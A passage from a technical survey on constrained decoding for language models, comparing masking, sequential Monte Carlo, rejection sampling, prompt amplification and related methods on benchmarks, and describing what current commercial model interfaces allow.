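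- **Goal inference:** translating a description of a block-stacking goal into a planning language. The checker simulates a correct plan and tests whether it reaches the stated goal.
- **Molecules:** writing a drug-like compound in a standard chemical notation.
- **Patterns:** writing a string that matches one of 402 patterns too complex for a finite-state machine.

Local control draws one text with the right next-token probabilities but no weights. Sample-and-verify generates ten unconstrained drafts and discards the invalid ones. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also generates ten drafts with unconstrained tokens, but checks them during generation and replaces those that fail with copies of surviving drafts. Its "twist" is the checker itself rather than a trained predictor. The corrected method combines adaptive weighted rejection sampling with sequential Monte Carlo and uses five drafts.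 The table gives the score, then the seconds per example. The molecule score measures drug-likeness from 0 to 1, and the other scores are the share of correct outputs.

| Method | Text-to-SQL | JSON | Goal inference | Molecules | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.530, 0.79 s | 0.683, 2.37 s | 0.032, 1.07 s | 0.150, 0.52 s | 0.570, 0.10 s |
| Local control | 0.569, 1.07 s | 0.781, 3.78 s | 0.18, 0.77 s | 0.568, 0.58 s | 0.993, 0.13 s |
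| Sample-and-verify | 0.600, 2.76 s | 0.845, 6.24 s | 0.205, 4.55 s | 0.539, 1.96 s | 0.781, 0.28 s |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.596, 2.89 s | 0.866, 6.31 s | 0.479, 3.20 s | 0.549, 2.04 s | 0.796, 0.20 s |
| Corrected method | 0.608, 5.33 s | 0.903, 10.51 s | 0.528, 2.62 s | 0.568, 1.52 s | 0.990, 0.36 s |

Sample-and-verify scores higher than local control on text-to-SQL, JSON and goal inference, and lower on molecules and patterns. Only the gap on patterns is large compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals overlap on the other four tasks.

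The direction of the differences still makes sense. On SQL and JSON, more than half of ordinary drafts are correct, so ten drafts usually include a valid one, and selecting it preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. Local control has only one draft and can steer it to a point where no valid ending exists. The JSON checker makes this more likely because it accepts some openings that cannot lead to a valid document. For molecules and patterns, the checker allows an opening only if a valid ending exists, so local control rarely reaches such a point.

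Sample-and-verify does badly on patterns because its drafts tend to fail on the same ones, as retries on a single prompt do. Although 57% of ordinary drafts match their pattern, for 22% of the patterns none of the ten drafts matches. Local control can produce strings that the model would almost never write without it.

The corrected method scores as well as any other on all five tasks, within the margin of error, but it isn't always worth the extra time. On SQL it takes almost twice as long as sample-and-verify for a difference of 0.008. On molecules and patterns it does no better than a single locally controlled draft. Its clearest gain is in goal inference, where it is faster and far more accurate than sample-and-verify. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also does well there with ordinary tokens, so much of the gain comes from checking early and copying the surviving drafts. The checker for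 this task also uses a good deal of information about the answer, because it simulates a correct plan, so the result is weak evidence about rules that test only form.

Lipkin and colleagues repeated the pattern task with a smaller and a larger model:

| Model | Base model | Sample-and-verify | Local control | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.9% | 37.3% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
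| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 78.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 85.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The advantage of local control over sample-and-verify shrinks from 58 points to 14 as the model grows, mainly because the larger model matches more patterns unaided. Ten drafts help the 70B model very little, since it fails on particular patterns rather than at random. The 1B model with local control matched more patterns than the 70B model with ten drafts, in about a seventh of the time. However, the task only requires matching a pattern, and a small model with local control would not write a better report than a large one.

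The 70B model ran on four GPUs and the smaller models on one. In both cases the program generated each method's drafts in parallel, but a service that charges by the token would bill for every draft.

### How much the weights contribute

Loula and colleagues ran a companion study that separates the effects of the grammar, the weights, the slower checks and resampling. They tested seven methods with ten drafts each on three of the same tasks and on data science problems in Python. The slower checks included simulating plans, testing whether each column in a query belongs to the right table, and running unfinished Python code. The table shows the scores for the base model, a grammar mask alone and the full method.

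| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Python | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | not used | 0.559 |
| Full method | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The Python results have no grammar row because Llama 3 70B already wrote grammatical code. Its failures came from how the code ran, which no grammar could prevent.

Most of the improvement came from the extra, slower checks. Weights alone gave small gains on three tasks and none on goal inference. With the slower checks in use, correcting the mask with weights improved only text-to-SQL. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may distort code and queries less than ordinary prose. Adding a better checker would probably help more than correcting the mask with weights.

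Resampling improved every task except text-to-SQL and reduced the number of drafts needed. On three of the four tasks, the full method matched or beat weighting finished drafts while using a tenth as many drafts. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because many of them run only at the end of a clause or statement.

Outputs with higher weights were also more likely to be correct. In goal inference, the correlation between an output's relative weight and its correctness was 0.79 with the full method, compared with 0.14 when the weights reflected only the grammar.

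### Revising a single draft

A program can make the same correction with one draft at a time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes repeated random changes to a text and accepts them at a rate that leads to the target distribution. In the simplest version, the program writes a masked draft x, then a fresh masked draft y, and replaces x with y with probability

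$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{w(y)}{w(x)}\right)$$

In the five-digit task, the method always replaces 00000 with a string that starts with 1, but makes the opposite change only one time in sixteen. The frequency of 00000 falls from 50% to 6.9% after five steps and to 5.9% after ten. Other versions keep the beginning of the draft and rewrite the rest. Every intermediate draft is valid, so the user can stop at any time.

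With Llama 3.1 8B and ten steps, starting afresh each time reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. Versions that kept part of the draft reduced it by a little more than half. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also had the model write test files for the database program SQLite, a task on which only 2 of 500 unconstrained drafts were valid. They gave 100 files to a fuzzer, a tool that mutates test inputs to explore as much of a program as possible. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the program's branches with files from masking and 33.7% with files from the best version of their method. But ranking the three versions by coverage reversed their order by KL divergence. The versions differed little in coverage, but the results suggest that fuzzing benefits from some kinds of variety that KL divergence doesn't measure.

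AdapTrack corrects a draft while writing it. When the checker forbids likely tokens, the program recalculates how probable its earlier choices should have been, and may change one. In the PyTorch example, it first writes `matrix`, which has a probability of 60.46%. The checker then forbids `rank`, which holds nearly all the probability of what follows. With that branch removed, `matrix` should have had a probability of 0.55%. The program therefore keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise chooses a different opening.

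The procedure is exact on the five-digit task. After a leading 0, the rule forbids a 1 in each of the next four positions, and the program keeps the 0 with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 in turn. Their product is 2/17, and the model starts with 0 half the time, so 00000 appears 1/17 of the time. For the general case, Li and colleagues prove only that the method preserves the relative odds of texts it has explored. The method assumes that any unexplored opening can always lead to a valid text, so it can abandon a poor opening for a worse one.

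Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions that need a longer name in version 2 of the TensorFlow library. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right version-2 name 7% of the time without control, 18% with masking and 55% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files of real code that used such functions, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. For version 2, AdapTrack called the model about 60% more often than masking did. Going back at most eight tokens was nearly always enough, but function names are short. A mistake in an essay's first paragraph could be hundreds of tokens back.

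Rejection sampling can also use failed drafts to avoid repeating invalid openings. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a method that does this while still sampling exactly from the target distribution. In the five-digit task, a failed draft of 01101 shows that nothing valid begins with 01. Removing that opening lowers the chance that the next draft starts with 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. ASAp, an older method by Park and colleagues, also records invalid openings but masks every draft, so its early outputs are always valid but may be far from the target distribution. It can need thousands of samples before its outputs start to approach that distribution.

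### Learning the correction in advance

All these methods do extra work for every request. If thousands of requests share a grammar, a program can instead learn the correction once. Özgü and colleagues do this with SHIM, a FUDGE-style predictor for grammars. They draw 1,000 unconstrained drafts, label each as valid or invalid, and train a small classifier on the next token and the states of the parser and lexer. During generation, the classifier reweights the tokens that the mask allows.

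In tests with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the simpler of SHIM's two classifiers lowered the average KL divergence from the target to 0.04, compared with 0.16 for masking, and improved on masking for 12 of the grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp was also farther from the target than masking. SHIM was probably faster than masking because it avoided openings that forced long endings. In small timing trials, the Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output, and constrained adaptive rejection sampling took about four times as long to produce its first one.

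Masking was already close to the target on most of these grammars, leaving little to correct. SHIM also made results worse in a few cases, including one of four SQL queries, where the divergence rose from 0.25 to 0.38 with the simpler classifier. SHIM learns from valid drafts that the model writes unaided, so if only one draft in ten million passes, as with Qwen3-8B's balanced parentheses, 1,000 drafts will almost certainly contain no positive examples.

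Learned twist functions can also represent constraints that no parser can check. Loula and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Zhao and colleagues trained such functions for sequential Monte Carlo, but note that this approach requires resource-intensive fine-tuning for each new problem.

Ctrl-G, another method from 2024, replaces the trained predictor with a calculation on a hidden Markov model, as TRACE does. Its constraints are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, so it can require particular keywords but can't handle the unlimited nesting of a full SQL grammar. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also point out that it isn't guaranteed to converge to the target distribution, because the hidden Markov model is an approximation.

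Sequential Monte Carlo can correct that approximation. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), an automaton, with or without a hidden Markov model, proposes tokens and helps score unfinished drafts. The weights account for how these proposals differ from the language model. The method guarantees valid text within any token budget, so a length limit no longer cuts off a JSON object before its closing brace. On function calls, sentences with required keywords, and SQL, it approached the target distribution with far fewer drafts than masked proposals needed.

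### Where the corrections fail

Weights and resampling can only choose among texts that some draft has started. In the PyTorch example, masking chooses the correct function about 20% of the time, so a batch of five masked drafts misses it about 33% of the time and a batch of ten about 11%. When every draft misses it, copying the best one doesn't help. Loula and colleagues note that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes the drafts. Better proposals lower that number, which is why guidance and weights work well together.

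Resampling, like guidance, fails when a constraint gives no signal until the end. Every draft keeps the same weight until the last paragraph, so the method reduces to sample-and-verify. A poor predictor can be worse than none, because resampling may eliminate a draft that scores low early but would have ended well, and later weights can't restore it.

Weights also can't restore valid text that an overly strict checker forbids, because that text never appears in a draft. StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% of one set of TypeScript problems without a type checker, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the checker.

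Most of these corrections need next-token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo with a pass/fail checker could in principle work without them, because it samples tokens as usual and only discards and copies drafts. But it has to stop the model partway through a text and resume from any saved draft, which an interface that returns only finished replies doesn't allow.

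## Direct tests of prompting against token-level guidance

In their hard-constraint tests, Lipkin and colleagues compared token-level control with selecting among drafts. Those tests don't show whether token-level control works better than simply prompting the model, which takes far less computation. Answering that requires running both methods on the same model and task, and few studies do.

### One constraint at a time

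Ashok and Póczos (2024) say their paper, *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, was the first to compare methods such as FUDGE with prompting on instruction-trained models. They tested nine methods and baselines on models with 7 billion parameters. In each stylistic task, the model had to write a continuation of a text that was non-toxic, positive, about world news, sensational or exciting. Each method wrote one continuation for each of 50 openings (20 for world news), and three paid annotators scored each continuation from 1 to 10 for the required style and for fluency.

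The prompt was a single untuned sentence, such as a request to continue with a positive sentiment. FUDGE used a predictor trained on the model's own outputs. NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding had the model continue the text after each candidate token and scored the result. Reranking generated a batch of continuations with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, and then used a classifier to choose among them. The table gives the style scores for Mistral 7B Instruct.

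| Required style | Prompt | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 6.56 |
| Positive | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| World news | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.16 |
| Sensational | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 6.75 |
| Exciting | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 6.75 |

Prompting had the highest score in every row and the highest fluency of the four methods on every task. FUDGE beat reranking on three tasks, nearly tied with it on world news and lost to it on positive tone. Many of the gaps are about half a point, roughly the size of the standard deviations reported with the scores, so prompting's consistent lead is better evidence than any single row. On a sixth task, writing an ironic story, Ashok and Póczos reported no scores for FUDGE or NeuroLogic because both were very slow.

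Programs checked the structural constraints. The figures below are pass rates for the same model, and they don't include FUDGE.

| Requirement | Prompt | NeuroLogic | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five words | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| One to ten words | 78% | 8% | 2% |
| Exactly one sentence | 88% | 50% | 6% |
| Exactly three sentences | 88% | 96% | 78% |
| Exactly two verbs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly one noun | 0% | 0% | 0% |
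| No pronouns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NeuroLogic won on the three-sentence constraint, which ordinary drafts often satisfy, and did very badly on short word counts, which they almost never satisfy. This is probably because its lookahead needs some continuations to pass. If the model's usual continuation runs to forty words, every candidate fails a five-word limit and gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the choice of token. A token mask could enforce the limit by forbidding the end token until the fifth word is complete and then forcing it, though the text might stop mid-thought. The word-count results therefore show a weakness in this kind of lookahead but provide little evidence about token-level control in general.

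The last three rows look suspicious because it is very unlikely that every continuation from all three methods avoided words like "it" and "we". A checker that never recognised any noun, verb or pronoun would give the same results.

### Why other results favour guidance

In the DOC ablation, adding token-level guidance to a system that already used prompting and reranking made stories follow their outlines more closely. This doesn't contradict the 2024 benchmark, because Ashok and Póczos tested whether guidance can replace an instruction, whereas DOC tested whether guidance adds anything once the prompt already describes the event. In the benchmark, apparently only the prompted runs told the model which style to use, and there was no full test of an instruction and guidance together. DOC also used a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

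The stylistic tasks also required little control, so a method can do well on them without changing the model's distribution much. Without any instruction or guidance, the base version of Mistral scored 6.48 for non-toxic text and 7.26 for positive text, while a human writer (Ashok) scored 7.92 and 8.04.

Token-level guidance could add more to prompting as the number of constraints grows. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of passing one constraint from 2% to 80%. The distance to the target distribution falls from 3.9 nats to 0.2, which leaves guidance almost nothing to contribute, and an imperfect predictor may do more harm than good. With ten independent constraints at 80% each, the joint pass rate is 11% and the remaining distance is 2.2 nats, so guidance can help if its predictors are good enough.

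A larger comparison of older systems seems to favour guidance. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 systems on the same prompts and scored them with the same classifiers. GeDi, guiding a GPT-2 model, produced text on the right topic 84% of the time, compared with 56% for a prompted Llama 2 70B. Both achieved the right positive or negative tone 91% of the time. When both tone and topic had to be right, PPLM succeeded 52% of the time and Llama 2 48%.

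However, the models differ, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The PPLM figure is also hard to compare because PPLM had a setting for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for every system. PPLM took 14.6 seconds per text, compared with 1.9 for the much larger Llama 2.

Lorandi and Belz also found that DExperts, whose developers had reported 95.4% success on neutral prompts, reached only 50.5%. Half of those texts were supposed to be positive and half negative, so a system would score 50% if its guidance had no effect. Another system in the study hit the right combination of two tones and four topics 12.5% of the time, which is also the rate expected by chance. Both results look more like controls that never took effect than like weak ones. The difficulty of getting old guidance code to work matters to anyone who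 wants to use it, but a failed set-up is poor evidence about the method.

### Word statistics against a prompt

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests prompting, GeDi, DExperts and a simpler method of its own, SWAI, on the same Llama models. SWAI scores each token by how much more often it occurs in texts with the desired property than in others, and has no predictor of the finished text. In a collection of requests between Wikipedia editors, for example, "Thanks" has the highest score for politeness. At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores, which multiplies their odds against the other half by about 4.5.

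One task was to rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and another was to make requests polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o classified each text into one of the task's three classes. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs that matched the target class, along with their perplexity.

| Method | Reading level | Perplexity | Politeness | Perplexity |
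|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37% | 12.0 | 57% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39% | 11.9 | 22% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35% | 13.1 | 69% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 85% | 8.9 | 77% | 25.9 |

SWAI's gain here is in pass rate. On reading level, its perplexity was also lower than the prompt's. On politeness, perplexity rose by about 40%, although it fell with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The two older guidance methods did not reliably beat the prompt. On reading level, the detailed scores for DExperts match those produced when the judge puts every text in the same class, which suggests another failed set-up.

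An and colleagues used base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, which put prompting at a serious disadvantage. Prompting scored 37% on reading level, barely above the one in three expected by chance. An instruction-trained version of the same model might do much better, but they did not test one.

Two other details make the size of the gain uncertain. SWAI's length limit was 650 tokens for elementary texts and 1,000 for advanced ones, which could have helped the judge tell the two levels apart. The methods also appear to have written different numbers of texts. In the main comparison, all the prompting percentages fit a total of 97 texts and all those for GeDi and DExperts fit 77, but SWAI's fit neither. Still, the word scores clearly matter, because when An and colleagues shuffled them among the tokens without changing anything else, accuracy on reading level fell by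 28 to 46 points, depending on the class.

SWAI is less useful for adjusting degree, because a user who wants a slightly more advanced text can't count on getting one by adding more to the logits. Adding 1.0 gave 65% accuracy on reading level and adding 1.5 gave 85%, but larger amounts lowered accuracy.

### Amplifying a prompt

A program with access to the logits can give a prompt the strength setting that it otherwise lacks. It runs the model twice at each step, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this for system prompts with the formula

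$$z = z_{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}})$$

Here z<sub>sys</sub> are the logits under the system prompt that the user wants followed, and z<sub>def</sub> are those under a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". Setting α = 0 gives ordinary prompting. Like DExperts, this is a form of contrastive decoding, but both sets of logits come from the same model and no training is needed.

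Suppose that an instruction to be formal changes the probabilities for the first word of an email as follows.

| First word | No instruction | Instruction | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Hello | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Dear | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The ratio of the second column to the first plays the same role as FUDGE's predictor, and a larger α raises that ratio to a higher power. The ratio reflects only what the model associates with the instruction, so if the model misinterprets a rule, amplification strengthens the error. Amplification can also make odd word choices more likely. If the instruction raised the probability of "Esteemed" from 0.1% to 1%, amplification would raise it further, to about 6% at α = 1 and 22% at α = 2.

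Dong and colleagues tested the method on five instruction-trained models. The most relevant benchmark they used is IFEval, which contains constraints that programs can check, such as length and format. The table shows the share of individual constraints met under strict checking.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
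| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3% | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.9% |

At α = 1, the average gain is 3.1 points. The paper's text gives 5.2, but its table does not support that figure. Llama gained 8.5 points and the other four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with the plain prompt. These are per-constraint rates, so they don't measure how often a text met all its constraints.

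Amplification helped more when the prompt was badly worded. Dong and colleagues wrote the IFEval system prompts in five styles for Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores across the styles ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1, so even the lowest amplified score was above the highest unamplified score.

The largest changes came when the prompt asked for something that a helpful assistant normally avoids. When told to imitate a student who is weak at mathematics, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of problems right. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. But when told to imitate a strong student, the model also dropped from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2, so the higher strength damaged its ability as well as changing its role.

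In another test, the model was instructed to answer only questions in one field, such as medicine. With a plain system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 18% of questions from other fields. Amplification at α = 1 raised that to 61%, but it also made the model refuse more questions in the allowed field, where its acceptance rate fell from 99% to 73%.

Dong and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing the default second prompt with one that described an assistant who answers everything regardless of its role. The difference between the two sets of logits then reflected whether to stay within the field. At α = 3, Llama refused 63% of outside questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. However, it refused only 5% of outside questions written to get past the restriction.

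Amplification can also bring the degree of a trait closer to the level requested. When asked to write like someone of a given age between 6 and 25, Qwen-2.5-14B missed the right reading level by an average of 3.4 school grades. The error fell to 2.1 grades at α = 1 and 1.8 at α = 2. None of the five benchmarks measures fluency, so how much amplification reduces quality is unknown, apart from the losses at high settings. Amplification takes about twice as much computation as ordinary generation.

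### Sliders against prompted scales

People often struggle to say how much less formal they want a text to be. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny" or "concise", into sliders. Each slider sets λ, which replaces 1 + α in the formula above. The phrase has no effect at λ = 0 and works as an ordinary instruction at λ = 1, and the slider goes up to 3. With "playful" set to 3, an explanation of language models began by comparing one to "a super-smart gossip squad".

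When the user changes an exact requirement, such as three paragraphs or a particular audience, the interface rewrites the prompt instead of scaling the requirement's effect, because doubling the effect of "three paragraphs" would not produce six.

Zhang and colleagues compared the token-level method with instructions such as "formality: 2/7" on Qwen3-8B. Using 100 writing requests and 35 attributes, they asked for each of seven levels and had a language model rate the results from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rise in the rating for each one-level increase in the requested level, which would be 1 with perfect calibration.

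| Attributes controlled at once | Prompted scale | Token-level control |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Token-level control made the output respond more strongly to the setting in all three cases. Both methods weakened as more attributes were combined. The program measures each attribute's effect separately and adds the effects together, which ignores interactions between them, just as adding FUDGE predictors does. The number of model runs per token is also the number of sliders plus two, so three sliders take five runs, though a GPU can process these in parallel.

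The steeper slope is an average, and the steps didn't all have the same effect. The seven levels in this test corresponded to values of λ from −10 to 10, and the effect stopped growing at about 3.3 (level 5), so levels 5, 6 and 7 produced much the same intensity. Levels 1 to 3 used negative values, which push the text away from the attribute. The finished interface doesn't offer negative values, so the slopes in the table may not carry over to the narrower range that users got.

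Token-level control did best on qualities the model rarely shows unprompted. The slope rose from 0.10 to 0.99 for "tense" but fell from 0.34 to 0.10 for "friendly", perhaps because the model is friendly by default and the word changes its probabilities very little. The ratings are imprecise, since the judge agreed only moderately with human raters. Zhang and colleagues did not measure fluency.

They also had 12 people use the sliders and an ordinary chat interface to reproduce target texts, each defined by four preferences. On average, the results matched 3.61 of the four preferences with the sliders and 3.31 with chat. This small gain reflects the whole interface, which also suggested preferences, highlighted the words each slider affected and kept a map of earlier versions. Most participants still preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks.

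### Many constraints and larger models

None of these studies compares how often the same model meets three or more constraints at once with prompting and with token-level guidance. The three-attribute test of the sliders comes closest, but it measures how strongly each attribute responds to its setting. A text can respond to all three settings and still miss every target.

*C³TG* (2025) set a target strength for each of four attributes in three example stories and asked three people to judge the results. Model Arithmetic, which combines probabilities at each token, lost fluency and often distorted the intended style. A prompted model stayed fluent but drifted from one or more targets. Three stories chosen to illustrate a competing method are thin evidence, though one would expect this pattern from adding several imperfect signals at every token.

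For programming, *TreeCoder* (2025) reports that models ignored many constraints that appeared only in the prompt, especially those concerning types and execution, and recommends enforcing them during decoding. A program can check many of the rules of code exactly, so this result is only weak evidence about whether token-level guidance would help with a letter that must meet ten requirements.

Real prompts also contain nested constraints. A request for a table may specify its columns, and one column may have its own length limit. *IFHierBench* (2026), a benchmark for nested constraints, points out that existing control methods treat each constraint as a property of the whole response, and that it is unknown whether these methods transfer to nested constraints.

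The largest model in any of these same-model comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies tests guidance on a current frontier model. Dong and colleagues' results give no clear basis for extrapolating to larger models. The gain on IFEval at α = 1 rose from 1.2 points for the 7B version of Qwen-2.5 to 2.1 points for the 32B version, but the smaller Llama gained far more than any of the Qwen models.

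## Choosing and combining methods for a given task

Published comparisons are a weak guide to a new task, because results vary so much with the model, the prompt and the constraints. A team can learn more from a small trial on its own inputs.

Suppose a program has to turn customer complaints into JSON records. Each record needs a date, a category from a fixed list, and a summary of 40 to 60 words in a formal tone.

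### Sorting the constraints

The choice of method depends on how early and how reliably a program can detect a failure. A program can check JSON structure while the output is still incomplete, so a token mask can enforce it. Formality is a matter of judgement, so the options are prompting, reranking and, with enough access to the model, token-level guidance.

A mask could enforce both word-count limits, but many summaries would then stop mid-sentence. Counting the words in each finished record and rejecting those outside the limits avoids this but takes more drafts.

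Before generating anything, it's worth writing one record by hand that meets every constraint. If nobody can, the constraints probably conflict. The record also tests the checkers, since any checker that rejects it is too strict.

### Running a pilot

In a pilot, the team runs the prompt it expects to use on a sample of real inputs and records whether each draft passes each constraint and whether it passes all of them.

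Suppose none of 50 drafts passes. If each draft passes with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is 0.058. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore just under 6%. At that confidence level, a pass takes at least about 17 drafts on average, but the true average could be 50 or 10 million. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

A few passes are much more informative. With 10 passes in 50, the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 11% to 33%, or 3 to 9 drafts per pass. This is precise enough to show that rejection is feasible, but not to set a budget.

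These intervals assume independent drafts. Because retries on one input tend to fail together, 50 drafts for one complaint say little about the next one. A better pilot might use 50 complaints with four drafts each. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two drafts for the same complaint, n drafts in groups of m are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 drafts are worth 80. The groups also show whether retries help at all. If most complaints pass either four times or not at all, they don't.

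When the joint pass rate is too low, the per-constraint results usually show where to start. If dropping one constraint raises the rate from 0 in 50 to 20 in 50, the team can reword that constraint, enforce it with token masking, or handle it in a separate step.

### What current models allow

As of late 2026, the large commercial providers offer good support for schemas but little access to probabilities.

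OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let developers submit a JSON schema that the output must follow, but each supports a different part of the schema language. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists support for text patterns, number ranges and array sizes. Google's *Structured outputs* lists number ranges and array sizes but doesn't list patterns. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* allows simple patterns but not limits on number ranges or text length.

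Most of Anthropic's software helpers remove an unsupported limit, such as a minimum of 100, from the schema and add it to the field's description, where it serves as an instruction to the model. Some then check the finished output against the original schema. A developer who still sees the limit in the code could mistake it for one enforced by token masking.

Even a supported schema does not guarantee a valid record. OpenAI and Anthropic warn that a refusal or a length limit can produce output that breaks the schema. Claude may also return a category capitalised differently from the list, so a program should ignore case when it compares them. When a developer turns on a schema, Anthropic adds a description of the format to the system prompt, so comparing Claude's answers with and without a schema measures the effect of the changed prompt as well as that of the mask.

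Access to probabilities is much more limited. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched in September without log-probabilities or a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings from any request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Getting probabilities from this family therefore requires turning off reasoning, even though reasoning is one of the more effective ways to improve compliance.

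Anthropic provides an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and for logit bias, a setting that adds a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens. It gives no error message, so a program that uses logit bias to ban a word will run without banning it. Each request returns only one draft, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature below 1. Values above 1 have no effect, so a developer who wants more varied drafts has to vary the prompt.

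Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Google Cloud documents a setting that returns them, but the forum user J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor 3.6 Flash returned any, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that the software for Google's newer interface omits the setting.

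Log-probabilities are useful even when a program can't change them. For example, a developer can ask a model whether a summary is formal and use the probability of "yes" as a graded score for reranking. Asking for the answer as plain text is safer than using a schema. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that those models stopped returning log-probabilities when a schema was turned on.

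Some methods also need to continue a saved draft. Developers used to do this by prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models reject prefilled replies. A program can paste the draft into the prompt and ask for a continuation, but doing so changes the base distribution.

Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware gives access to all the logits. Hosted open-weight models may give less access, although AWS's *Structured output* describes schema enforcement for open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock. The table shows what each level of access allows.

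| Access | Methods it allows | Methods it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text only | Prompting, revision, rejection, reranking | All token-level control |
| Finished text and a schema mode (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2) | The above, plus masking for supported schemas | Custom masks, predictors, prompt amplification, importance weights, resampling of partial drafts |
| The above, plus log-probabilities (GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off) | The above, plus graded scores from a yes-or-no judge | Much the same, because the program can read probabilities but not reset them at each step |
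| All logits (an open-weight model on one's own hardware) | Every method | None |

Many teams use commercial models that don't support token-level guidance, which leaves them with reranking. To use guidance, they would have to switch to an open-weight model, but a stronger commercial model may follow the prompt well enough to make guidance unnecessary. The pilot can test both models.

### Comparing costs

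With rejection, the cost per accepted text is the cost of one draft and its check, divided by the pass rate. A method that multiplies that cost by g therefore saves money only if it multiplies the pass rate by more than g.

Prompt amplification roughly doubles the computation per draft. If it raises the pass rate from 20% to 35%, each accepted text takes as much computation as 5.7 ordinary drafts, compared with 5 for plain rejection. If it raises the rate to 50%, the figure falls to 4. When more than half of ordinary drafts already pass, a method that doubles the computation can't reduce the total per accepted text, because the pass rate can't double. Guidance may still succeed on individual prompts where ordinary drafts almost never pass and generating more of them won't help.

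A FUDGE-style predictor that checks 200 candidates per token makes 30,000 predictions for a 150-token record, whereas reranking eight drafts takes eight calls to a scorer. But the predictor can be thousands of times smaller than the scorer, so the only way to find out which method is faster is to time both.

The fastest checks should run first. Counting words takes almost no time, so the program can discard drafts of the wrong length before a judge reads them.

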